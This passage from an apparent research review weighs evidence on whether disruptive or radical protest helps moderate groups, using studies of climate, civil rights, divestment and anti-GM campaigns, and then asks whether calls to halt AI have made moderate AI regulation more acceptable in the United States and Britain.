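Weak supporters and non-aligned people, whom a movement needs in order to grow, were the most put off. Activists' friends are the people a tactic affects least, so their reactions are a poor way to judge it.

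Muñoz and Anduiza couldn't separate the effect of the violence from that of the events around it, because the public heard about the riots, the eviction, the police's use of batons and foam projectiles, and politicians' statements together. Interviews from a day or two on either side of the riots show no fall in support, though they cover fewer than 100 people. The fall becomes clear only when the comparison covers at least five days on either side, so reactions to the riots may have caused much of the fall.

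The survey asked about the 15M as a whole, not about a moderate organisation within it. Muñoz and Anduiza suspect that a positive flank effect requires citizens to distinguish a movement's moderates from its radicals, and that most know too little about the movement to do so. This fits the assimilation effect, where the 15M is the broad category that includes the rioters.

The 2020 Black Lives Matter protests against police violence in the United States point the other way. Eric Shuman, who also worked on the Dasch experiments, and colleagues combined a dataset of all these protests with survey data. The protests were linked to greater support for police reform but not to lower prejudice. A mixture of peaceful and violent protests was linked to increased support among conservatives living in liberal areas. The researchers caution in the University of Groningen's *Protest movements with limited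 violence can sometimes be effective* (2022) that protests "may not be effective for every kind of goal".

This is a correlation in one subgroup, and the places where protests turned violent probably differed from the rest in other ways. The killing of George Floyd had also put police violence in the news everywhere. Most importantly, the result concerns support for police reform, not for any organisation, and a conservative could want reform just so that the unrest would stop.

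### Three years of Just Stop Oil

Most of these studies cover a few minutes or a few weeks. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) covers the group from its launch in early 2022 until March 2025, when it announced the end of its disruptive protests. British newspapers mentioned Just Stop Oil far more often than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. This supports Ozden's point about reach.

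The group didn't get the coverage it wanted. Newspaper databases most often filed the articles under civil unrest, followed by crime, and only about 14% mentioned oil and gas licences. In a random sample of articles, the share that quoted activists roughly halved between April 2022 and June 2023. Even in the sympathetic *Guardian*, the share that clearly stated the group's demand fell from 19 of 27 articles in April 2022 to 2 of 34 in June 2023.

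Berglund and colleagues then asked 250 people what Just Stop Oil wanted. Although 83% had heard of the group, only 17 of the 250 knew that it opposed new production and was not demanding an immediate end to all fossil fuel use. Experimenters can tell participants that a group has a moderate demand and radical tactics, but newspaper readers may never learn the demand, or may assume from the tactics (and, in this case, perhaps the name) that it is extreme. Any AI safety group that blocks roads to ask for audits runs the same risk.

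Only 16% of the public had a favourable view of Just Stop Oil, but concern about climate change stayed high. Support for a ban on new oil and gas licences fell in mid-2023 and had recovered by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the Conservative government's arguments about energy security, because most people didn't know the ban was Just Stop Oil's demand. Media coverage of licences did rise and fall roughly in step with coverage of the group, and it grew from 106 articles in March 2023 to 1,304 in August. Berglund and colleagues conclude that the group helped to make licences a political issue without turning the public or policymakers against climate policy.

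The harm to protesters is clearer. The government cited Just Stop Oil when it justified tougher protest laws, which then applied to everyone. Ministers also used the group to attack the opposition. The energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Labour nonetheless won the next election and kept its policy of banning new oil and gas licences.

No one knows what would have happened to licences or protest laws without Just Stop Oil, and the study did not measure support for moderate groups. Two of its three authors disclose that they have belonged to other climate groups that practise civil disobedience.

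### Support for whom?

Many of these results are compatible if "support" means different things in different studies. Two further sets of experiments help to separate support for activists from support for their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes studies by Nylund and colleagues in which 178 Australian students and 511 British people read about either a peaceful rally or a blockade with spray paint. The extreme tactics could turn people against the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that the tactics reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action. Philippe Joly and colleagues likewise found that people disliked obstructive protests, but their support for the activists' goals did not change significantly.

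| Whose support | Fell | No reliable change | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group using the tactics | *The activist's dilemma*; the French experiment; Nylund and colleagues | | |
| A separate moderate organisation | | Dasch and colleagues (US); Kane; the French experiment | Simpson and colleagues; Social Change Lab; Dasch and colleagues (UK) |
| The movement as a whole | Muñoz and Anduiza; the French experiment | Nylund and colleagues | |
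| The cause or its policies | *The activist's dilemma*; the French experiment | Nylund and colleagues; Joly; Social Change Lab; Berglund and colleagues | Shuman and colleagues |

The table gives every study equal weight, although the French experiment is by far the largest. Still, none of the researchers who asked about a separate moderate organisation reported that it lost support. When anyone other than the radicals lost support, it was the movement as a whole or its policies. An AI organisation worried about donations therefore has less to fear from disruptive protesters than one trying to pass a bill.

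### Who is watching, and what they can compare

The same protest also affects different people differently. In the American experiment by Dasch and colleagues, support for the peaceful group rose significantly only among people who already sympathised with the cause. This is partly because the experiment measured support by asking whether people would join a protest or give money, which opponents of a cause are unlikely to do in any case. Social Change Lab found a weak trend towards polarisation. As people became more aware of Just Stop Oil, those who felt little connection with Friends of the Earth tended to support climate policies less, while those who felt close to it tended to support them more.

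The effect of violence is less clear. Climate Matters' *How (radical) protest affects publics* summarises a 2025 evidence review by Chamberlain and Madsen, who concluded that a negative flank effect is more likely when violence is involved and that the backlash often reaches moderates. Barcelona fits this, but the experiments with violent groups mostly don't, since the moderates gained or stayed level. One likely reason is that the invented articles used in experiments state exactly which group was violent. After a real riot, people have to work that out from hostile politicians, activists' denials and incomplete news reports.

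Disruption can also cross a moral line without anyone being hurt. Hendrik Meyer, who studies German coverage of climate protest, suggests that blocking cars in Germany may have provoked the kind of reaction that violence provokes elsewhere. Meyer and colleagues found that German media usually linked Fridays for Future, a moderate youth movement, to its demands, but linked the road-blocking Last Generation mainly to extremism and crime. Right-wing populist outlets tended to portray both groups as criminal.

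Simpson, Dasch and Social Change Lab all presented moderates and radicals close together, which may be unusual, since people reading the news often see a single report about a single protest. *Do Words Matter* tested that situation with 1,907 British participants, who earned up to £2 by counting zeros and could then give some of it to a climate charity. In an exploratory analysis, readers of neutral reports tended to find radical tactics less acceptable and less effective, and these judgements were associated with smaller donations. Hostile reports seemed to lower donations slightly, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.052).

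Moderates don't always gain when people see both groups together. Kane's participants saw both and gave the peaceful group no extra support. But readers who don't see a moderate group can compare the radicals only with the cause itself. A moderate AI organisation that wants to benefit from someone else's blockade would at least need to be quoted in the same article.

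## What did radical wings do for moderates in past movements?

Moderate civil rights organisations in the United States received more money as Black radicalism grew, but riots in the same years pushed white voters towards politicians who promised "law and order". Unlike survey experiments, historical studies can follow a movement for decades. But nobody can observe the 1960s without the radicals, so researchers mostly disagree about what would have happened in their absence.

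### Donations to civil rights organisations

Herbert Haines tested the popular belief that militant activists had turned white Americans against the whole civil rights movement. He ranked seven organisations from moderate to radical, with the National Urban League and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) at the moderate end and the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) at the radical end. He then collected figures for 1952 to 1970 on their "exogenous income", meaning money from outside sources such as foundations, churches, unions, companies and the government.

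Moderate civil rights groups' income generally rose from 1957 onwards as militancy grew, whereas a backlash among donors should have reduced it. The movement's total income increased sharply in the 1960s, while SNCC and CORE generally received less after 1965. Haines concluded, in a 1984 article and a 1988 book, that the radicals had helped the moderates to raise money.

Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, pointed out that Haines had estimated or lacked 46% of the income figures. This is less damaging than it sounds, because Haines was trying to explain the income of moderate organisations such as the NAACP, for which he had thorough records. CORE and Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference refused to disclose their full accounts. Morgan also noted that Haines analysed no income for the Black Muslims or the Black Panthers, although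 he credited both with making the moderates more acceptable. Haines's figures therefore can't show whether the most radical groups lost donors to the moderates.

The donors' motives are harder to establish. The Ford Foundation spent 2.5% of its domestic programme money on grants relating to African Americans in 1965 and 40% in 1970, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Haines's theory would explain the increase as a wealthy institution turning to moderates because radicals alarmed it. But the foundation also had new leaders in those years, and its staff were pressing it to support racial justice more openly. The two explanations overlap, since unrest in the cities may have influenced the new leaders and the staff.

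Haines also looked at legislation. Congress met old demands of the NAACP and the Urban League when it passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964 and the Voting Rights Act in 1965, during what he saw as a racial crisis. But the Black Panther Party formed only in October 1966, so it can't have contributed to either law. The disruption that preceded the laws was largely sit-ins, marches and boycotts. The laws are therefore better evidence that nonviolent disruption can help moderates than that armed militancy can.

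### White voters and the riots

Donors are a small and unusual group. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) instead studied how white voters responded to Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. It compared counties that had a protest within 100 miles in the two years before a presidential election with similar counties that did not. To approximate white voters' behaviour, some analyses included only counties where at least 90% of residents were white.

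In those counties, nearby nonviolent protest raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 percentage points, while nearby violent protest lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points, depending on the data and method. The Democrats were by then the party of civil rights laws, so Wasow treats their vote as a rough measure of support for Black interests. It doesn't measure support for any moderate organisation, but moderates needed sympathetic politicians to win.

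Counties with riots may have differed from other counties in ways that also affected their votes. To address this, Wasow compared wetter and drier places after King's assassination on 4 April 1968, when 137 violent protests broke out. Rain tended to keep people off the streets, and rain in one week of April shouldn't affect how people vote in November except by preventing a riot. The comparison therefore comes close to assigning riots at random.

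By this method, the riots lowered the Democratic vote by 5.6 to 7.9 points in counties that were at least 90% white. Rain earlier or later in April, when there were few riots, had no clear relationship with the vote. Ordinary comparisons of counties gave a loss of only 1.6 to 1.8 points. All the methods indicate that the Democrats lost votes, but the largest estimate is more than four times the smallest.

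Wasow then simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the assassination and the riots that followed. Using a loss of about 2 points in the affected counties, he found that the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the simulations. This assumes that all the votes Humphrey lost went to Nixon. Some may have gone to George Wallace, a third-party candidate who opposed civil rights, in which case Humphrey would have won fewer of the simulations.

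News coverage is a plausible reason for the different reactions. Wasow analysed 3,213 newspaper articles about 500 randomly chosen protests. Articles about nonviolent protests used terms such as "civil rights" more often, while those about violent protests more often mentioned police, looting and shooting. Journalists still wrote about rights when police attacked peaceful protesters, but wrote about riots when protesters were violent and police held back. Violence by protesters also led to longer articles, closer to the front page, but the extra attention radicals gained was focused on public order.

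### Why donors and voters could react differently

Haines and Wasow can both be right because they studied different people. A foundation head worried about riots can give money to the Urban League, but a worried voter does not have that option and may choose the candidate who promises more police.

Governments responded to unrest with both concessions and tougher law enforcement. Wasow cites research by Richard Fording, who found that political violence by African Americans led to more welfare spending under certain conditions, and by Ryan Enos and colleagues, who found that violent protest in Los Angeles made voters more liberal on some education ballot measures. Other researchers linked unrest to higher spending on policing. The Civil Rights Act of 1968, which Congress passed a week after King's death, banned housing discrimination, as moderates had wanted for years, but it also contained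 an anti-riot provision, supported by conservatives, that put new restrictions on protest.

The 1960s riots are an extreme case. Wasow studied a period with more than 750 violent Black-led protests and acknowledges that fewer protests might have had a different effect or none. Enos, whom Blei interviewed, also cautioned against drawing lessons for the present, because the destruction in the 1960s was far greater and racial tension was near its peak for the century.

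Olzak and Ryo (2007), in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, come closer to separating the effects of demands from those of tactics. They found that the movement protested more often when its organisations had a wider variety of goals, and was more likely to get the policy it wanted when they used a wider variety of tactics. A movement can become more varied without becoming more radical, for example when one organisation files lawsuits while the others march. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that a wider range of demands directly helps a movement get the policy it wants.

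### Armed groups alongside peaceful campaigns

Testing whether radicals usually help moderates requires data on many movements, including those that failed. Chenoweth and Schock examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, all of which aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or gain independence. Because all of these demands were radical, the comparison is only about violence.

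| Armed group active at the same time | Campaigns | Fully successful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 35 (60%) |
| Separate from the campaign | 19 | 10 (53%) |
| Emerged from within the campaign | 29 | 12 (41%) |

Campaigns without an armed group did better, but the difference could be due to chance. Campaigns with either kind of armed group succeeded 46% of the time, about 14 points less than campaigns without one, with a margin of error of about 19 points. Chenoweth and Schock also ran ten statistical models that accounted for factors such as democracy and population. Armed groups were associated with a lower chance of success in all ten, but the association was never statistically significant.

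The data are too sparse to show that armed flanks make no difference, although people often summarise the results that way. Reliably detecting a gap of 14 points would take about 185 campaigns of each kind, and there haven't been that many. The results make a large general benefit from armed groups unlikely, but they are compatible with considerable harm.

If armed groups harm campaigns, they may do so by reducing turnout. Adjusting for country size, campaigns with an armed group had about 50,000 participants at their peak, and those without one had about 100,000. When Chenoweth and Schock also adjusted for turnout, the difference in success rates fell to 2 or 3 percentage points.

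Low participation could also lead to violence, because a campaign that attracts few people may look hopeless and its frustrated members may then take up arms. This reverse causation would produce the same figures even if armed groups had never put anyone off, and Chenoweth and Schock acknowledge that their data can't rule it out. A harsh government could also cause both by frightening some people away from marches and driving others to violence.

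Chenoweth and Schock examined four campaigns in more detail. In Burma in 1988 and in South Africa from 1952 to 1961, the peaceful campaigns failed, and armed groups appear to have harmed them. In the Philippines from 1983 to 1986 and in South Africa from 1983 to 1994, the campaigns succeeded, and armed groups both helped and hurt them. They concluded that large campaigns often succeed despite violent flanks, "but seldom because of them".

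Other political scientists have reached different conclusions from similar data. Elizabeth Tompkins found in 2015 that radical flanks made state repression more likely and reduced turnout afterward, but did not necessarily harm a campaign's overall progress. Margherita Belgioioso and colleagues argued in 2021 that terrorism by a fringe can give a moderate nonviolent campaign an advantage, which fits the bargaining explanation.

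These disagreements are partly about which cases to count. Chenoweth and Schock complain that most studies reporting a positive effect examine a single movement, usually a liberal one in the United States. Writers tend to choose famous movements, which often became famous by winning. Movements that had radicals and lost get less study, which makes it easy to credit the radicals in the movements that won.

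William Gamson avoided this problem by randomly selecting 53 American protest groups from 1800 to 1945. Groups willing to use force tended to do better, but a moderate group was no more likely to succeed when a more militant group was pursuing the same general interests. So a campaigner can cite Gamson as evidence that militancy helps militants, but not that it helps the moderates alongside them.

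### Bill McKibben and fossil fuel divestment

The campaign for universities to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies is a closer parallel to a lawful campaign for an AI halt. The American environmentalist Bill McKibben and the group 350.org launched it in 2012. In *Rolling Stone* that year, McKibben called the industry "Public Enemy Number One to the survival of our planetary civilization". Students pressed their universities to divest, and the campaign said it wanted to revoke the industry's social licence, or public acceptance of its business.

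Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman used text-analysis software to examine 42,000 news articles about climate change from 2011 to 2015, and published the full study in 2019. They first traced mentions of McKibben, 350.org and divestment (Vox, 2017), then looked at how the rest of the climate debate changed as these mentions became more common.

The researchers' article in The Conversation, *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate*, reports that divestment spread rapidly as a topic. Previously marginal policies, such as a carbon tax and a carbon budget (a limit on total emissions), gained ground in the coverage. Journalists also wrote more about "stranded assets", meaning oil, gas and coal reserves that would lose their value if governments limited emissions.

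Schifeling and Hoffman describe something closer to translation than to the contrast effect. Financial journalists and investors turned a moral attack on the oil industry into a question about risk, which *The Economist* and Bloomberg could cover without judging whether oil companies were evil. Insurance companies and the Governor of the Bank of England then discussed it too. A radical demand may therefore help moderates most when it contains a claim that more cautious people can restate in their own terms.

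The campaign achieved little of what it directly asked for. The Conversation reports that by 2017 only a limited number of institutions had divested and the major companies' share prices had hardly changed. *Strategic Gestures in Bill McKibben's Climate Change Rhetoric* discusses other critics, who thought McKibben relied too much on symbolic gestures. Schifeling and Hoffman reply that a campaign can fail against its target and still change the public debate.

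They studied newspaper coverage and did not measure whether readers became more favourable to a carbon tax, whether moderate environmental groups gained members or money, or whether the campaign led any legislature to pass a law. An article that mentions a carbon tax may be attacking it. More coverage of moderate policies is at most a step towards a positive radical flank effect.

The study also had no comparison group, because every newspaper was exposed to the same world events. Australia introduced a carbon tax in 2012 and repealed it in 2014, which gave journalists a reason to write about carbon taxes regardless of what American students did. Oil prices collapsed in late 2014, which made the value of oil reserves a natural subject for the business press. Governments were also preparing for the Paris climate conference of December 2015.

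The idea of stranded assets also predated the campaign. Carbon Tracker, a financial think tank, had published a report on "unburnable carbon" in 2011, and McKibben used its figures in the *Rolling Stone* article. Here the radical spread an argument that moderates had already made. Hoffman's description is consistent with this. In the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*, he says that few journalists had been writing about such issues and that McKibben's campaign "made them mainstream".

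Schifeling and Hoffman make one comparison, with Naomi Klein's book *This Changes Everything*, which blamed capitalism itself for climate change and had far less influence on the coverage than McKibben did. They suggest that a position can be too radical to affect the mainstream. But McKibben, unlike Klein, had an organisation, student activists and a specific request that a university could accept or refuse. Those advantages might explain the difference just as well as Klein's more extreme position.

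### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops won a near-halt on a new technology, which climate and civil rights activists rarely did. In June 1999, five European Union (EU) governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM products. The EU approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004.

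The radical wing of the campaign against GM crops included groups that wanted a complete ban and activists in Britain and France who destroyed crops. In July 1999, Greenpeace members led by its British director, Peter Melchett, cut down part of a GM maize trial in Norfolk. A jury later acquitted them of criminal damage. More moderate groups asked for labels so that shoppers could choose, and the EU adopted labelling and tracing rules in 2003.

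The order of events fits a positive radical flank effect, since the moderates got their labels while the radicals were demanding a ban. But the radicals also got much of what they wanted. In 2015 the EU let member states ban cultivation on their own territory, and more than half did so for all or part of it. In Gupta's game this would count as a gain for the whole movement.

Factors other than protest may explain most of Europe's resistance to GM food. In 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE ("mad cow disease"), after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. GM food reached European shops soon afterwards, when trust in food regulators was low. Shoppers also saw little benefit to themselves in crops designed mainly to help farmers. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients because they feared losing customers, and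 governments could block approvals without confronting a large domestic industry.

The case shows that democracies can restrict a promising technology for years over the objections of the companies selling it. It is weaker evidence that extreme demands or crop-pulling caused the restrictions. In the United States, which had no comparable food scandal, farmers adopted GM crops widely and Congress did not pass a national labelling requirement until 2016.

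### When do moderates gain?

Researchers have proposed several conditions that make a positive effect more likely, but have tested hardly any of them. Grandy and Hiatt, who studied American hydroelectric plants, wrote that no earlier work had both proposed and tested factors that determine whether the effect is positive or negative. The factor they chose was how much discretion regulators have. Walton College's *The Business and Politics of Radical Protest* reports that they examined nearly 800 licence applications, which makes discretion one of the better-supported conditions. However, only 5% of the applications were withdrawn or rejected, so the evidence is about companies whose projects usually went ahead.

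The most widely cited condition is clear distance between moderates and radicals, which is also the moderates' choice in Gupta's game. *Harmony in Discord* (Rooney, 2024) explains that in Gupta's theory governments and companies must first recognise that the movement contains different groups. Moderates can then show that they are separate by condemning the radicals or working through official channels.

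The Texas women's movement fits this condition. So does the largely peaceful 15M, which lost support after the Barcelona riots, when many people may not have known who was responsible. Chenoweth and Schock found a hint of the same pattern, since campaigns did worst when the armed group had come from within the campaign, but this result was only marginally significant in the simple comparison and disappeared once they allowed for other factors. The divestment study suggests that distance may matter less for a lawful campaign, since investors could talk about stranded assets without first denouncing McKibben.

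Rooney tests Gupta's conditions on the civil rights movement, with the NAACP as the moderates and the Black Panthers as the radicals. Rooney picked this movement because scholars had already found a positive effect there, which illustrates the selection problem. The test can show that the conditions were present in a success, but not that they were absent from failures.

Low polarisation is another proposed condition, listed by the journalist Chris Mooney in *Mother Jones* in 2013. In a sharply divided country, opponents have more reason to present the radicals as typical of the whole movement, and their supporters are more willing to believe it. Schifeling and Hoffman suggest nearly the opposite in The Conversation. They argue that radicals may be especially useful on polarised issues such as American climate policy, because a direct challenge would meet firm resistance, while a shift in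 the terms of debate gives companies and politicians room to reconsider. Both views are plausible, but neither is based on a comparison of more and less polarised debates.

Mooney also listed existing momentum as a condition that makes radicals useful to moderates. If some reform already looks likely, a government may prefer to pass a moderate version rather than keep dealing with the radicals. This is sensible but very hard to test, because momentum would also help moderates win without radicals. We can therefore learn little about what the radicals contributed from a run of moderate victories in favourable times.

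Timing within the protest cycle may also matter. Belinda Robnett and Rebecca Trammell argued in a 2004 conference paper that radicals help moderates while protest is at its peak and authorities have not yet made concessions, but are more likely to damage the moderates' reputation once the movement is in decline. The civil rights movement broadly fits this pattern, with major laws in 1964 and 1965 and a voter backlash in 1968. But the tactics changed over the same years, from mainly nonviolent protest to hundreds of riots. Wasow's results suggest that this change alone could have turned voters away at any stage of the movement.

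## Have calls to halt AI made moderate regulation more acceptable?

Calls to halt AI have probably done little to make moderate regulation more acceptable to American voters, most of whom already supported it. Their effect on politicians is harder to judge, because campaigners have tended to make their biggest demands just when a new model or an alarming incident was giving governments other reasons to act. Most of these calls have come from peaceful groups, so the effect of their demands is easier to separate from the effect of their tactics than in studies of the 1960s.

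### To whom is a halt radical?

The contrast effect requires an audience that finds the larger demand extreme, and the American public may not. In a national survey in 2023, the year of the first prominent call for a pause, 2.5% of respondents thought AI development was too slow, 30% thought its pace was fine, and 19% were unsure, so just under half thought it was too fast. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, which reports these figures, also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 72% of Americans wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up. When the pollsters gave more detail, support for slowing down did not change, but support for speeding up rose to 15%. On balance, the detail seems to have moved undecided people towards faster development.

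The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes the survey behind the 64% and 73% figures that the institute released with its superintelligence statement. Pollsters surveyed 2,000 adults after giving them a short description of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe also had 64% support. Only 12% opposed strong regulation, and 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible".

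The meaning of these figures depends heavily on small choices of wording. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the 64% who opposed building superhuman AI for now into 30% who want it never to be developed and 34% who would allow it once it is confirmed to be safe. Only the first group clearly wants anything as strong as the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill. The institute's 73% figure for regulation is for "slow, heavily regulated" development, so respondents who wanted strict rules without slower progress had no accurate answer. Hardin quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That follows from the 5% figure only if everyone who was unsure, or who wanted development to continue under ordinary rules, counts as an opponent of the race.

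The AI Policy Institute's poll of June 2026 is the newest of these surveys, and its results look like this beside the older ones:

| Survey | Position | Support |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | Slow AI development down, instead of speeding it up | 72% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | "Slow, heavily regulated" development | 73% |
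| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No AI smarter than humans until companies show they can control it | 82% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban, instead of mandatory standards | 21% |

A pollster could use the June 2026 results alone to argue either that four fifths of Americans want to stop superintelligence or that four fifths don't want a ban. The table also can't show a trend, because no question appears in it more than once.

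In the Future of Life Institute's figures, 73% of voters favor heavy regulation and 12% oppose strong regulation, so contrast with calls for a halt could win over only about 15%.

Calls for a halt are more plausibly making moderate regulation look reasonable to legislators and company executives than to the general public. No survey in this literature asked them directly, but *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries, compared elite respondents with everyone else. It defined elites as people with high education, a high income and a managerial or professional job, which describes most members of Congress and their senior staff. Elites had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than other respondents, but a stronger preference for government authority over company self-regulation. People with these preferences might well find a halt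 excessive and a public testing agency sensible. But the elites in the study were not legislators, and they weren't judging a halt.

### Agreement without much interest

Politicians can ignore what a majority wants if it doesn't care much about the issue. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States and Britain, in June 2025. When asked to name important problems, people ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The paper cites research showing that when the public pays little attention to an issue, policy depends mainly on elites and institutions. This would explain how Congress could go three years without acting on a measure with over 70% support.

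Internet searches are a rough measure of whether extreme demands have drawn attention to the issue. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the 2023 pause letter, the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. This suggests that the pause letter did not make many ordinary people curious about regulation, although people can care about a subject without searching for it, and the letter's organisers were partly addressing governments.

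Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about AI's effects on jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while messages about existential risk, the argument most halt campaigners use, did worst in every demographic group.

Interest had grown by September 2026, but much of the growth concerned AI's environmental impact and local data centres. Cappelletti reported a poll in which 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the increase, and the pollsters also found wider worries about data centres near people's homes. A senator whose constituents are angry about a data centre has a reason to support some AI bill, even without having heard of the campaign to ban superintelligence.

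### From the pause letter to the first rules

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 33,700 people eventually signed. They wanted AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused, but the labs did not pause.

Governments acted within months of the maximal demand in March 2023. In July, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models internally and externally before release. In October, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests. In November, Britain held the Bletchley Park summit, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI risks. The March demand might therefore seem to have led to moderate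 regulation.

One problem with this explanation is that the letter also made moderate demands. It asked for new regulators, audits and legal liability for harm, and officials who agreed with those parts needed no contrast effect to support them. If officials were responding to alarm among scientists, the Center for AI Safety's statement could also have produced the same result without the letter. The statement came out ten weeks later and asked for no policy, only for people to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* says the statement was meant to establish a consensus about risk, while the letter asked for a specific policy by a specific time. Some of the rules also predate both documents, including the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, nearly two years before the letter.

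OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a simpler explanation. It made millions of people aware of the technology and probably prompted both the letter and the laws.

The American measures also didn't last. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), President Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in 2025 and waited more than 16 months to issue a fuller order in its place. Public support for regulation stayed high throughout. The pause letter may have widened what a president could do about AI, but it didn't oblige the next president to act.

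### After the call for a prohibition

The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence is a slightly better test, because no major model release prompted it. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, Meghan Markle, five Nobel laureates and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Center for AI Safety took this breadth as a sign that opinions were changing. The breadth suggests that prominent people on the left and right no longer feared ridicule for holding the view, which is a shift in the Overton window if the window means what people can discuss. But the organisers chose whom to approach, so the list can't show how common the view had become.

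The statement did not obviously lead to moderate laws. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 about three weeks before it came out, and the law's history has more to do with his 2024 veto of a stricter bill, SB 1047. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Meanwhile, the federal government was moving against regulation. Bowden notes in *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* that Congress spent key parts of 2025 debating a ban on state AI regulation, and that Trump was renewing calls for such a ban when Sanders went on television to ask for a pause.

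In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the first American halt bill of the year, which would stop the building of AI data centres. Sanders's office presented it in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". In June, two House members circulated a draft of the FRONTIER Act, a moderate bill that would require independent evaluators to assess AI companies' models, and they introduced it in July. This order is consistent with a positive radical flank effect, but two bills three months apart are weak evidence of one, and Congress had been discussing testing rules since 2023.

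### What ControlAI achieved

ControlAI began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024, with no existing contacts and about three people working on the outreach full-time. lgonza reports in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* that by 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed the group's statement, 93 in Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The signatures came from more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting went on to sign. Members of a community that works with ControlAI wrote the assessment, and ControlAI commented on a draft.

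ControlAI wants a prohibition on superintelligence, but the lawmakers signed a statement that calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" in Britain, not a prohibition. The statement warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and describes binding regulation as something the government has already promised. Labour had put it in its 2024 election manifesto, months before ControlAI's campaign began. The 125 signatures show that an organisation with a maximal goal can recruit politicians to a moderate demand that was already inside the Overton window, but they are weak evidence that the maximal goal made the demand more acceptable.

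ControlAI gained parliamentary supporters faster than Zero Hour, a small British climate campaign, but signed up MPs more slowly than the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership. Zero Hour won the support of 246 MPs and peers in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI gained 125 signatories in 16 months, or 94 a year, but only 70 a year counting just those in Westminster, as the Zero Hour figure does. The People's Pledge signed up 87 MPs in about a year, while ControlAI had only about 47 after 16 months, since its Westminster supporters were split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords. However, the People's Pledge had a sympathetic press, early support from Boris Johnson and an issue that every MP already knew.

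ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that recruiting for its campaign became easier after the first 40 to 50 supporters, because they introduced colleagues and others felt safer joining. By contrast, lgonza estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British constituents produced only 5 to 10 signatures. This fits Lehman's definition of the Overton window, in which the limit is what politicians believe they can safely support. That belief seems to have changed when politicians saw their colleagues sign, and hardly at all because of emails from voters.

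Support for a ban came afterwards. Some MPs were calling for a prohibition by December 2025. In March 2026, a cross-party group proposed an amendment, written with ControlAI's input, that would let ministers order the shutdown of AI systems and data centres in an emergency. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who drafted it, later introduced a bill to ban superintelligence altogether, which ControlAI had drawn up. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* points out that private members' bills of this kind very rarely become law. In July, the Labour peer Luciana Berger was leading a push through ControlAI for official recognition of AI as a security threat, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

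In Britain the demands mostly went from mild to strong. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more willing to agree to a larger one. The provocation claim predicts the opposite order.

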